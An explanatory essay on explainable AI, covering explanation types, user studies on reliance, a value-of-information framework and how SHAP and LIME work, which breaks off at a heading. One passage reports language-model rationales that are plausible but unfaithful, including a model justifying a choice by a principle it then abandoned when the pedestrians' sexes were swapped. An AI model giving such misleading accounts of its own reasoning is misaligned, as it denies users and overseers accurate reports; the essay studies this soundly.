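# How explanations of AI models guide decisions, and how to choose between explanation methods

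## Who acts on an explanation, and what kinds there are

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It usually does this with explanations, which are information about why a model gave an output, shown to a person with the output. For instance, a bank's software may recommend that a loan officer refuse an application and list the facts about the applicant that most influenced the recommendation. The idea goes back half a century, to the rule-based programs known as expert systems. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe today's work as a second wave, set off by the popularity of machine learning.

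People want explanations of AI models because they have decisions to make. A loan officer must decide whether to follow a model's recommendation, and the applicant must decide whether to appeal. The test of an explanation is therefore whether it leads to better decisions than the best available alternative. That alternative may be a different kind of explanation, a simpler model, a statement of how often the model is right, or no explanation.

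### Models, features and predictions

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of facts about a case, called input features, and returns an output, usually a number or a category. The output is called a prediction even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels a skin photograph as cancerous. Developers usually choose a general form for the function, rather than writing it by hand, and run a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of past cases, called the training data.

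A made-up lender will serve as the running example. It scores each applicant with this rule:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × age of oldest account − 60

Income and debt are in thousands, and the age of the oldest account is in years. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and an oldest account of 2 years. Her score is −22, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 8 and an oldest account of 8 years, and scores 28. The rule is far smaller than the models people usually want explained, but anyone can check an explanation method's output by redoing the sum.

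Most modern models can't be checked this way. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, and a large tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. Modern language models have hundreds of billions of parameters (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). Even a developer who can see every parameter of such a model may be unable to interpret it, because hardly any of the numbers means something by itself in the way that "minus three for each thousand of debt" does. Readers instead get a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. Liao and Varshney warn that most of these methods approximate the model, so they leave out some corner cases and can misdescribe what it computed.

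Liao and Varshney write that people use models nobody can read because these are often more accurate on the data at hand, often need less preparatory work, and are available ready-made. They add that the gain in accuracy is not guaranteed, since a readable model can perform about as well when the data are well structured and the features meaningful. Using an unreadable model is therefore partly a choice, and explaining it is only one way to address the problem.

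### Four readers and what each can do

Liao and Varshney list five groups who ask for explanations: developers, business owners, decision-makers, people affected by the decisions, and regulators. Sorting them by what they can do after receiving an explanation leaves four groups, because business owners and regulators both make decisions about the model as a whole.

Decision-makers, such as a doctor reading a risk score or the loan officer looking at −22, receive the model's output as advice, which they can follow or overrule. They need appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

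The refused applicant cannot overrule the decision, but she can contest it, perhaps because the lender has the wrong figure for her debt, or she can change something about her finances and apply again. The European Union's data protection law requires that people in her position receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". But *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what such people want to know, argues that current explanations rarely meet their needs.

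A developer has more options, such as dropping a feature, correcting the training data or retraining the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, feature selection and better training data among developers' uses for explanations. Developers were also the main audience for a long time. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports from interviews that explanations of single predictions went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists who were checking a model before release, and seldom to the people who used its output. Chatbots have since begun giving written justifications to anyone who asks, but the earlier focus on developers helps explain the form of the older methods, many of which researchers built for inspecting models.

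Auditors and managers decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw a model. They care more about the pattern across all applicants than about any one applicant. Regulators and auditors may also demand rigorous documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* points out that this can conflict with the simplicity end users want. The 2019 interviews include organisations where executives promoted explainability but it sometimes became a formality, so demand from executives does not prove that explanations are used.

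A person's needs change even within one of these roles. Liao and Varshney describe a doctor who wants a general overview of a risk model when she starts using it, and the reasons behind a patient's score when she is treating that patient. For this reason, Liao and her collaborators tried sorting explanations by the user's question. They interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications of machine learning and collected more than 50 questions that users ask, in nine categories. Six of the categories concern how the model reaches its outputs, including why it gave one output, why it didn't give another, and what it would give if the input changed. The other three concern what data the model was built from, what its output is good for, and how well it performs, which an accuracy figure can show but an account of the model's reasons cannot.

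### The kinds of explanation

Feature attribution answers the question "Why this output?" by giving each input a number for its share in one prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" For the refused applicant, the answer would be three numbers, one each for income, debt and account age. The best-known methods are SHAP, which divides credit among the inputs using a rule from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model in the neighbourhood of one case. For pictures and text, software usually shows the numbers as a heatmap over the parts that counted most. Additive attributions like these measure each share against a reference case, whether or not the display shows it. For the lender, the average applicant is a natural choice.

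A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have given a different output. For the applicant, it might name a lower debt at which the lender would have approved her. This may be closer to what people mean when they ask "why". Liao and Varshney draw on a survey of the social sciences by Tim Miller, who found that people mostly ask for explanations when something unexpected happens, and that their "why?" often implicitly means "why this and not something else?" The applicant can't always make the change that would alter the decision, and the term "recourse" refers only to actions she can take.

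Example-based explanations show similar past cases and leave the comparison to the reader. The loan officer would see a handful of earlier applicants with similar finances and the outcome for each. These examples don't show which feature mattered, but an experienced officer may notice that the supposedly similar cases are not very similar.

Written rationales are explanations in prose, now usually generated by a language model. They also answer the question "why this output?", but with an argument instead of a set of numbers. A rationale can be plausible, meaning convincing to a person, without being faithful, meaning accurate about what the model computed. Herrewijnen and colleagues call such rationales "highly plausible, questionably faithful", partly because a language model produces its rationale by the same process as its answer, with no separate record of how it reached that answer.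 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that many plausible stories can be fitted to any behaviour after the fact.

Written rationales can still help predict a model's behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They gave a second model one of the first model's answers and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different case, once with the rationale and once without. Seeing the rationale closed 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. But 5% to 15% of the rationales were misleading enough that all five predictor models got the new case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car run into four men by a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians. The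 predictors were all language models, so the test doesn't show how people would interpret the rationales.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read the whole calculation, as with the lender's rule or a short decision tree, so there is no separate explanation to distrust. The reader can answer the broadest question, how the model treats any case, and can answer narrower ones with little extra work. In a small tree, for example, they can trace one applicant's path and then trace a path that leads to a different decision.

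The last kind of explanation describes what inside a neural network produced a given behaviour. Between input and output, a network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and which parts of the network produce the behaviour. Some methods translate activations into concepts a person would recognise, while others measure how much of an effect passes through one internal component. So far, the people who can use these explanations are mostly specialists, and Herrewijnen and colleagues see the complexity of the work as a barrier for everyone else. An auditor with expert staff might act on such a finding, but a loan applicant could not.

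### Understanding, trusting and deciding better

An explanation can help people understand a model, trust it to the right degree, or make better decisions, but evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another. Researchers also measure them differently. To measure understanding, they may ask people to predict the model's output or simply to rate how well they understand it. They usually measure trust with ratings too. Measuring decision quality requires a task with right answers, and the task should include cases where the model is wrong.

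*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) separates understanding a model from using it to make decisions. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its output. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so almost nothing varied except the presentation. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output. On ordinary apartments, following the model would have served them better than making their own adjustments. The model priced one unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high, and people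 who could see a formula corrected that price less than those who could not.

The result held up in a second experiment with 750 new participants. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the harm from transparency essentially disappeared. This suggests that the visible formula had drawn attention away from the strange floor plan. The participants were lay people on a crowdwork site, and professionals might do better. Still, the participants who understood the model best were no better at using it.

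People's trust in an AI can also be a poor guide to how well they decide with its help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI. Accuracy was 68% with the advice alone and 74% with an explanation added, though only 19 people were in the advice-only group. Participants trusted the AI more when it listed the ingredients it had recognised than when it showed similar plates (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale). When the advice was wrong, however, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% with the similar plates. A designer who chose the more trusted version would therefore have chosen the one that left people more likely to make a mistake when the AI was wrong. Liao and Varshney also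 cite an experiment in which placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, produced about as much trust as real ones.

Ratings are easy to collect, so when reading a new study it matters whether it measured people's ratings or their decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust, and that the two rose together. Both are measures of how people felt. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), where participants had decisions to make, explanations appeared to make people rely on the AI more, with no meaningful benefit to their average accuracy.

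Sometimes all three do move together. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this for logic questions but not for visual puzzles. On logic questions from the American law school entrance test, people who saw a language model's written rationale scored 72.5%, against 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, and they also gave the highest ratings for understanding and trust. The groups were small, with 20 people in each. In the puzzle study, 27 people worked in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they then saw an explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. Because confidence rose there without a gain in accuracy, participants' ratings alone could not show whether an explanation had helped them answer correctly.

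## How much an explanation can improve a decision

If an explanation raises people's accuracy by two percentage points in an experiment, that is a poor result when perfect use of the evidence would have added thirty points, but a good one when it would have added three. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) offers a way to distinguish these cases. It uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, and treats an explanation as information whose value is the improvement it makes possible in one specified decision.

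### Scoring a decision

To use the framework, a researcher must first describe the decision exactly. The state is the fact the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a patient has a disease. The actions are the choices open to her. A utility function scores every combination of action and state. The signal is whatever she sees before choosing, which may include an X-ray, a model's prediction and an explanation.

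The benchmark is an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal occurs with each state. On seeing a signal, this reasoner picks the action with the highest expected score. Averaged over all the signals that might turn up, the result is the best score anyone could attain with signal V:

R(V) = sum over signals v of P(v) × [the highest expected utility of any action, given v]

Without a signal, the reasoner knows only how common each state is, so it must take the same action every time. Its score in this case is R(∅). The signal's value of information is R(V) − R(∅), where R(V) is the score with the signal.

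In a made-up example, 30% of patients have a disease, and a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. A biopsy is therefore the better choice only when the patient's risk is above 0.5. If the doctor knows nothing about the individual patient, ordering a biopsy has an expected score of 0.3 and not ordering one scores 0.5, so R(∅) is 0.50.

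Suppose that every scan shows one of two patterns. Pattern A appears in 40% of patients and indicates a risk of 0.6, while pattern B appears in the other 60% and indicates a risk of 0.1. The ideal reasoner orders a biopsy when the scan shows pattern A, scoring 0.6 on average, and orders none when it shows pattern B, scoring 0.5. The best attainable score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54, so the scan is worth 0.04.

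The value of a signal depends on the decision it informs, so a signal can be informative about the disease and still be worth nothing. Suppose the doctor has a blood test instead of the scan, and it puts 40% of patients at a risk of 0.45 and the rest at 0.2. She now knows that some patients are more than twice as likely to be ill as others, but neither risk reaches 0.5, so she should never order a biopsy and the best score stays at 0.50. The test would become useful if missing a disease were worse. If skipping the biopsy scored 0.3 instead of 0.5, she should order one for the higher-risk group, and the best score would rise from 0.30 to 0.36.

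### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from most explanations

Most explanation methods take the input and the model's prediction and compute something from them, such as a number for each feature. Anyone who has both of those, and unlimited ability to calculate, could compute the explanation herself. Seeing it can't change her estimate of the risk:

P(state | input, prediction, explanation) = P(state | input, prediction)

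Her best action and her score are the same with or without the explanation. Decision theorists call such a signal a garbling of the original, because it can lose information but can't add any. The argument doesn't cover an explanation that brings in a fact from outside the case, such as a passage from a document the reader hadn't seen.

Hullman writes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability* that the upper bound on performance is "a property of the task, not the specific method" of explanation. If the case-by-case information would barely help even a user who made perfect use of it, no heatmap or list of features will make it more useful, and the task is a bad one for testing explanations.

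People aren't ideal reasoners, so an explanation can help them even when it wouldn't help the ideal reasoner used as the benchmark. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, distinguishes two ways this happens. An explanation can give the reader information about the state directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. It can also help her make better use of the input she already has. For example, a feature attribution lets a loan officer compare how the model uses debt with her own idea of how debt relates to default.

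How much an explanation helps a decision-maker depends on what she was doing wrong. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe people who perceive the evidence imprecisely, and an explanation may make the relevant part easier for them to see. Others understand the evidence but choose erratically, and they may benefit from a better sense of when the prediction is right. Someone who doesn't know how the features relate to the outcome, or how good the model is, has nothing to compare a feature attribution with. An explanation can help that person only by directly giving information about the outcome.

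Suppose the doctor in the example has the first kind of trouble, misreading the pattern on 25% of scans and acting on what she thinks she saw. When she mistakes A for B, she omits a biopsy and scores 0.5 instead of 0.6. When she mistakes B for A, she orders a biopsy and scores 0.1 instead of 0.5. On average, a misreading lowers her score by 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28, so her overall score is 0.54 − 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.47. If a heatmap over the scan cuts her misreadings to 5%, her score rises to 0.526.

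That is a gain of 0.056, more than the 0.04 the scan is worth to the ideal reasoner. The gain can be larger because the doctor started below 0.50, the score she would have got by never ordering a biopsy. Some of the gain came from undoing the harm she did by acting on misread scans. Anyone who misreads more than about one scan in seven would do better to ignore the scans.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman regard a gain larger than the value of information as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people how common each state is might have helped as well. Here, a doctor who learned that biopsies usually weren't worth ordering, and stopped ordering them, would improve from 0.47 to 0.50 without an explanation. The heatmap adds 0.026 to that, less than half of its apparent benefit.

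### Three values of an explanation

The framework defines three quantities. In the formulas, X is the full input, H is the set of decisions people make without the explanation, and B is the average score people actually achieve.

- Theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)
- Human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H)
- Behavioural value = B(with the explanation) − B(without it)

The theoretic value is the most that case-by-case information could add for a perfect user. In the biopsy example it is 0.04.

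The human-complementary value excludes whatever people's decisions already reflect. To calculate it, researchers collect people's decisions on a set of cases and work out how well the ideal reasoner could do if it saw only those decisions. For the doctor who misreads a quarter of her scans, the ideal reasoner would do no better than with no information. The patient has the disease 43% of the time when she wants a biopsy and 19% of the time when she doesn't. Her opinion is informative, but both figures are below 50%, so the best response is still never to order a biopsy. R(H) is therefore 0.50, and an explanation could still help her gain the full 0.04.

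The behavioural value is the effect of showing people the explanation, which researchers estimate by randomly assigning some participants to see it. It is 0.056 for the doctor, and it can be negative if the explanation misleads people.

Hullman recommends calculating these values in order. If the theoretic value is low, the researchers should find another task. If the human-complementary value is low, people already use most of the information in the cases, and there is little reason to expect an explanation to help them use more. An experiment with explanations is worth running only when both values are high, and researchers can then use the two figures to work out how much of the possible improvement people achieved. The first two steps take little work, because they need only past cases with known outcomes and some decisions from people working without the explanation.

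None of the three formulas distinguishes one explanation method from another before the experiment. To compare methods in advance, Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure how much of each value the explanation Z provides by itself. For instance, R(H and Z) − R(H) is what the ideal reasoner would gain from seeing the explanation alongside people's decisions, but not the input. They tried this on a chest X-ray task, using blood tests for the right answers and radiologists' reports in place of human decisions. The images contained information worth about 0.12 beyond the reports, but the heatmaps and similar cases contained little of it by themselves, so any benefit to a radiologist would have had to come from seeing more in the image.

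An explanation can be useful even when this figure is low. For example, a statement of a model's overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it gives no information about any particular one, but it can lead someone to rely on her own knowledge when the model is weak. This is one reason the three authors dispute the claim that an explanation must let its reader verify the advice.

### Two experiments seen again

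Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the framework to two earlier experiments that had opposite results and to a simulated audit of models trained on toxic text.

In the first experiment, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes (Lai and Tan, 2018, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*). The data contained 800 reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 that paid crowdworkers had invented, covering 20 Chicago hotels. A linear model trained on four-fifths of the reviews classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. Each participant saw three training examples and then judged 20 of those 320 reviews with one form of assistance. Eighty people received each form.

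Lai and Tan asked participants to judge whether reviews were genuine or fake. Without help, participants were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance. Seeing the model's verdict raised this to 61.9%. Adding two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake, raised accuracy to 69.7%, and adding a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words instead raised it to 72.5%. Another group saw a "random heatmap", which highlighted words picked by chance.

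Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed the second experiment, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, so that following the AI blindly wouldn't be the best policy. They had noticed that in the earlier studies they reviewed, including Lai and Tan's, explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would have done better alone. They chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, close to unaided human accuracy, and asked people whether each review was positive or negative. They paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

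The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words supporting the recommendation, highlighted words for both answers, or an adaptive version that highlighted words for both answers only when the AI was unsure. For a fourth version, a researcher picked the most convincing phrases by hand. Each group had about 100 people.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people shown the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. With highlights for the recommended answer, people scored 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing confidence alone for either set of reviews, and the hand-picked phrases did no better than the automatic ones.

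The reanalysis expresses both sets of results as behavioural values, meaning the change in the share of correct decisions:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel reviews | Similar examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Recommended answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
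| Book reviews | Both answers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Book reviews | Adaptive | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Book reviews | Hand-picked phrases | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Recommended answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beer reviews | Both answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Adaptive | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beer reviews | Hand-picked phrases | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

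Guo, Ustun and Hullman trace the difference to what people could already do. On the hotel reviews, people's own decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left a lot to gain. On the product reviews, adding the explanations to people's decisions gave the ideal reasoner almost nothing new. They say that someone applying the framework beforehand would have predicted that explanations wouldn't help with the product reviews. That is plausible, but they already knew the results, and a prediction published before an experiment would be better evidence.

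The random heatmap's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that explanations work by conveying information. It highlighted ten words chosen at random, which gave no information about why the model reached its verdict, yet it produced about two-thirds of the real heatmap's gain, and the two intervals overlap. This is most likely because any highlighting made people follow the model more. Since the model was right 87% of the time and the participants were barely better than chance, following it more often was bound to raise their scores.

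Lai and Tan's figures fit this reading. People who saw the real heatmap agreed with the model on 78.7% of reviews, against 73.4% for those who saw the random one. Someone who agreed with the model 78.7% of the time, regardless of whether it was correct, would have an accuracy of about 71%. The real heatmap group's accuracy was 72.5%, so almost none of it came from spotting the model's mistakes. They followed correct verdicts somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The real heatmap's content may have made it more persuasive, but the higher agreement doesn't show that it helped people judge when to agree.

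Comparing the heatmap only with no explanation would make the whole 0.10 gain look like an effect of the heatmap. Adding a meaningless explanation as a control shows how much of the gain has nothing to do with the explanation's content. The same increase in agreement with the model would harm people's decisions if the model were worse than they are at the task.

Participants who saw the verdict and a sentence saying the model was about 87% accurate scored 74.6%, slightly above the heatmap group. But when Lai and Tan falsely stated that the accuracy was 50%, people still followed the model more than they did with no accuracy figure. This effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant the model was right 5 times out of 10.

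Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was no more accurate than the participants, which made the push towards agreement easier to see. On the beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy stayed almost the same. On the book reviews, however, people who saw the highlights did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could already judge those reviews correctly on their own, and the researchers suggest that obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

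The reanalysis didn't cover a third task, which used 20 questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI got 65% of them right, and its explanations were short arguments adapted from a preparation book. Adding these arguments to the AI's recommendation and confidence didn't significantly improve people's decisions. Cohen and colleagues found a large gain from written rationales on the same test, but with much smaller groups and a comparison group that saw only the AI's answer. The third task's baseline was stronger because it also included the AI's confidence, which could explain at least part of the gap between the two results.

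### Attributions aimed at what people miss

If the useful part of a prediction is what people don't already know, an explanation could point to that part. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of SHAP designed to do this, called ILIV-SHAP (ILIV stands for "instance-level information value").

ILIV-SHAP gives each feature a share of the gain in score from adding the model's prediction to a person's decision. For a given case, this gain is the score an ideal reasoner would expect with both, minus the score expected with the person's decision alone. Ordinary SHAP instead divides up the prediction's distance from the average prediction. A feature that strongly moves the prediction can therefore get a small share under ILIV-SHAP if people already take it into account. Calculating these shares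 requires a sample of decisions that people made without the model.

Before testing the explanations, Guo, Wu and colleagues checked whether complementary information predicts improvement. They used existing data in which 1,088 people made judgments on four tasks before and after seeing an AI's confidence. They conclude that complementary information does predict improvement, but tasks with more of it did not always show a larger improvement. Judging art had the most complementary information (0.177) and the largest fall in squared error (0.058). A task about cities had the least (0.092), yet people's error fell by 0.034, compared with 0.014 on a census task with more complementary information (0.115).

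A preregistered experiment tested ILIV-SHAP by having 421 people each estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. They saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered scales. Participants guessed all the prices alone and then revised their guesses with an AI's help.

Half the design varied the AI. One model used all six facts, so it could make use of the two that people couldn't interpret. The other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that both were off by about 14% on average. The rest of the design varied the explanation: none, SHAP values, or SHAP values with highlights on the features where ILIV-SHAP showed a large complementary contribution. This table gives the fall in participants' average error, in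 percentage points:

| AI model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the disguised features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Used only the four familiar features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the model that provided information people lacked, the highlights increased the gain by about one point over both alternatives, and both differences were statistically significant. With the other model, they reduced it by about one point. Averaged over the two models, the three conditions were almost equal. The results support ILIV-SHAP over ordinary SHAP only for the model with complementary information, although Guo, Wu and colleagues say in their abstract that ILIV-SHAP is reliably better.

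Plain SHAP values made no appreciable difference with either model. The complementary information was also unusually easy to locate because the researchers created it by disguising two features. They call the study a proof of concept. In a hospital or a bank, it would be harder to isolate the information available to the model but not to the expert, and the expert might have private knowledge too.

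### What the framework needs

All of these calculations need past cases with known right answers. A hospital can check a scan against later tests. A lender can see whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. When the right answer is a matter of judgment, or nobody will know it for years, the calculations need a substitute for it.

The framework also needs a utility function, and people disagree about what it should be. Doctors may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a young patient than in an old one, for instance. The choice can change the result, as in the biopsy example, where one change in the scores made a worthless blood test useful. Guo, Ustun and Hullman offer a partial solution: repeat the calculation for every threshold at which a decision-maker might switch from one action to the other. If one signal is at least as good as another at every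 threshold, it is at least as good for any utility function. But in many comparisons, neither signal will meet this condition.

Participants also need to know the utility function. Hullman complains that researchers often give people one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another, which makes sensible choices look like errors. The product-review experiment has a mild version of this problem, because its participants earned extra money for passing 90% and 95% accuracy, while the reanalysis counted every correct answer equally.

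Almost every review or scan is unique, so a reasoner fitted to past cases could memorise the answers and appear perfect. To prevent this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar inputs and check that the reasoner does nearly as well on cases it wasn't fitted to. The resulting ceiling depends on the grouping, and they warn that it is guaranteed to apply only to people who also see the grouped signals. Participants in the two older experiments had read the full reviews, so the ceilings in the reanalysis are estimates that a careful reader could in principle exceed.

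People may also have information that isn't in the model's inputs, such as how a patient looked when she walked in. The framework accounts for this by treating people's decisions as a record of what they knew. If adding those decisions to the model's inputs raises the best attainable score, the higher score becomes the new upper limit. The framework can't detect information that people have but never act on.

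A reader of Hullman's post objected that the score leaves out some values. For example, a loan officer might learn from an explanation that the model rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure, and approve the loan for that reason. If the utility function includes only repayment, the explanation counts as having made the decision worse. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem itself is wrongly specified. Until then, a negative behavioural value can mean either that an explanation misled people or that it helped them consider something the researchers forgot to include in the utility function.

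## What feature attributions do and do not tell the reader

Ordinary SHAP values barely changed people's estimates in the house-price experiment, perhaps because few readers know what the values measure. Someone who sees a long bar beside "income" will probably conclude that income strongly affects the model's output, and perhaps that a higher income would help. Whether either conclusion is right depends on how the method calculates the bar's length.

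### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The members join one at a time, each gets credit for what the total gains on their arrival, and the rule averages this credit over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team and the model's output as the winnings. The share of feature i is:

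φ(i) = sum over sets S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's expected output given only this applicant's values for the features in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in expected output when her value for feature i is also known. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, this proportion is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one feature, and 1/3 for the set of two.

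Someone who knows nothing about the refused applicant would expect the average score of 28. Learning that her income is 30 instead of 40 lowers this by 20, since each thousand of income is worth 2 points. If the features are independent, the drop is 20 at whatever stage the news arrives, so every ordering gives the same answer. For a weighted sum like the lender's rule, the formula shrinks to weight × (value − average):

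- Income: 2 × (30 − 40) = −20
- Debt: −3 × (10 − 8) = −6
- Age of oldest account: 4 × (2 − 8) = −24

These add up to −50, which is exactly the gap between her score of −22 and the average of 28.

Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley formula is the only additive attribution that always accounts for the whole gap, gives no credit to a feature that is missing from the case, and never gives a feature less credit when the model changes to rely on it more. This result takes v as given, but there is more than one way to define v.

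One choice is which population to compare the applicant with. Suppose the lender compares her with first-time borrowers, whose averages are 25 for income, 6 for debt and 3 years for oldest account. Their average score is −16, and her attributions become +10 for income, −12 for debt and −4 for account age. Income now counts in her favour, and debt has gone from the smallest attribution to the largest, although the rule and the applicant are the same.

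Another choice is how to treat correlated features. Lundberg and Lee define v so that learning one feature also shifts expectations about any features correlated with it. To make the calculation easier, they then assume independence, as in the sums above. The two versions can give very different results. Suppose the lender's records also contain the applicant's own age, which the rule does not use but which rises exactly in step with the age of her oldest account. Under independence, her age gets 0 and the account gets −24. Under the original definition, each gets −12, because whichever comes first reveals the other. The original definition would therefore give the wrong answer to an auditor who wanted to know whether the rule uses the applicant's age. The drawback of assuming independence is that the software may have to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old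 with a 30-year-old account.

### What the numbers allow a reader to say

The loan officer can conclude from −20, −6 and −24 that the applicant scored 50 points below average, and that 20 of those points come from her lower income, 6 from her higher debt and 24 from her short credit history. This correctly answers "Why is her score below average?", provided the average applicant is the right comparison.

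The three figures don't show the effect of one more thousand of income. They also don't rank the changes she could make. Debt has the smallest attribution, yet cutting it from 10 to 2 would be enough to get her approved. And because the figures describe only the rule, they are not evidence that people with new accounts default more often, or that refusing her was a good decision.

If readers know that the rule is a weighted sum, they can work out the effect of a change by dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the average. Her income is 10 thousand below average and lowers her score by 20 points, so each extra thousand adds 2 points. This doesn't work if the model is nonlinear. Suppose a model is f(x) = (x − 5)², and x takes each whole number from 0 to 10 equally often. The average output is 10. Because x is the only feature, its attribution is the output minus 10.

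| x | Output | Attribution | Output after raising x by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | +6 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | −1 | 16 |
| 9 | 16 | +6 | 25 |

The attribution is +6 at both x = 1 and x = 9, but raising x lowers the output at x = 1 and raises it at x = 9. At x = 8, raising x by one adds 7 to the output, but the attribution is close to zero, so a reader might wrongly conclude that x hardly matters there.

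### How LIME fits a line near one case

LIME gets the direction right at x = 1 and x = 9 if it looks closely enough, because it fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of the case. As Lundberg and Lee restate it, LIME chooses the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

[ sum over samples z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² ] + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to explain, and each z is an altered copy of the case. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, so mistakes on those copies count more. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which discourages using many features. The candidate g is normally a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation.

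LIME's result depends on a hidden choice, the size of the neighbourhood. In the one-feature model at x = 1, a line fitted to the outputs at 0, 1 and 2 has a slope of −8, so raising x lowers the output. A line fitted with equal weight to all eleven values has a slope of 0. Both fits are valid, but a reader who sees only the slope can't tell which neighbourhood it came from.

The software also needs a way to alter the case. LIME usually switches features on and off. It switches off a word by deleting it, and an image patch by replacing it with the average of its neighbours. The meaning of "off" is less obvious for an income, and choosing one brings back the problem of the comparison population.

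Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb. They derive a weighting under which the same kind of fit returns Shapley values, and call the result Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to copies with nearly every feature switched on or nearly every feature switched off. Although SHAP explains one person's prediction, it isn't local in the way a slope is, because a copy that has almost nothing in common with the applicant can count as much as one that closely resembles her.

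### The impossibility theorems

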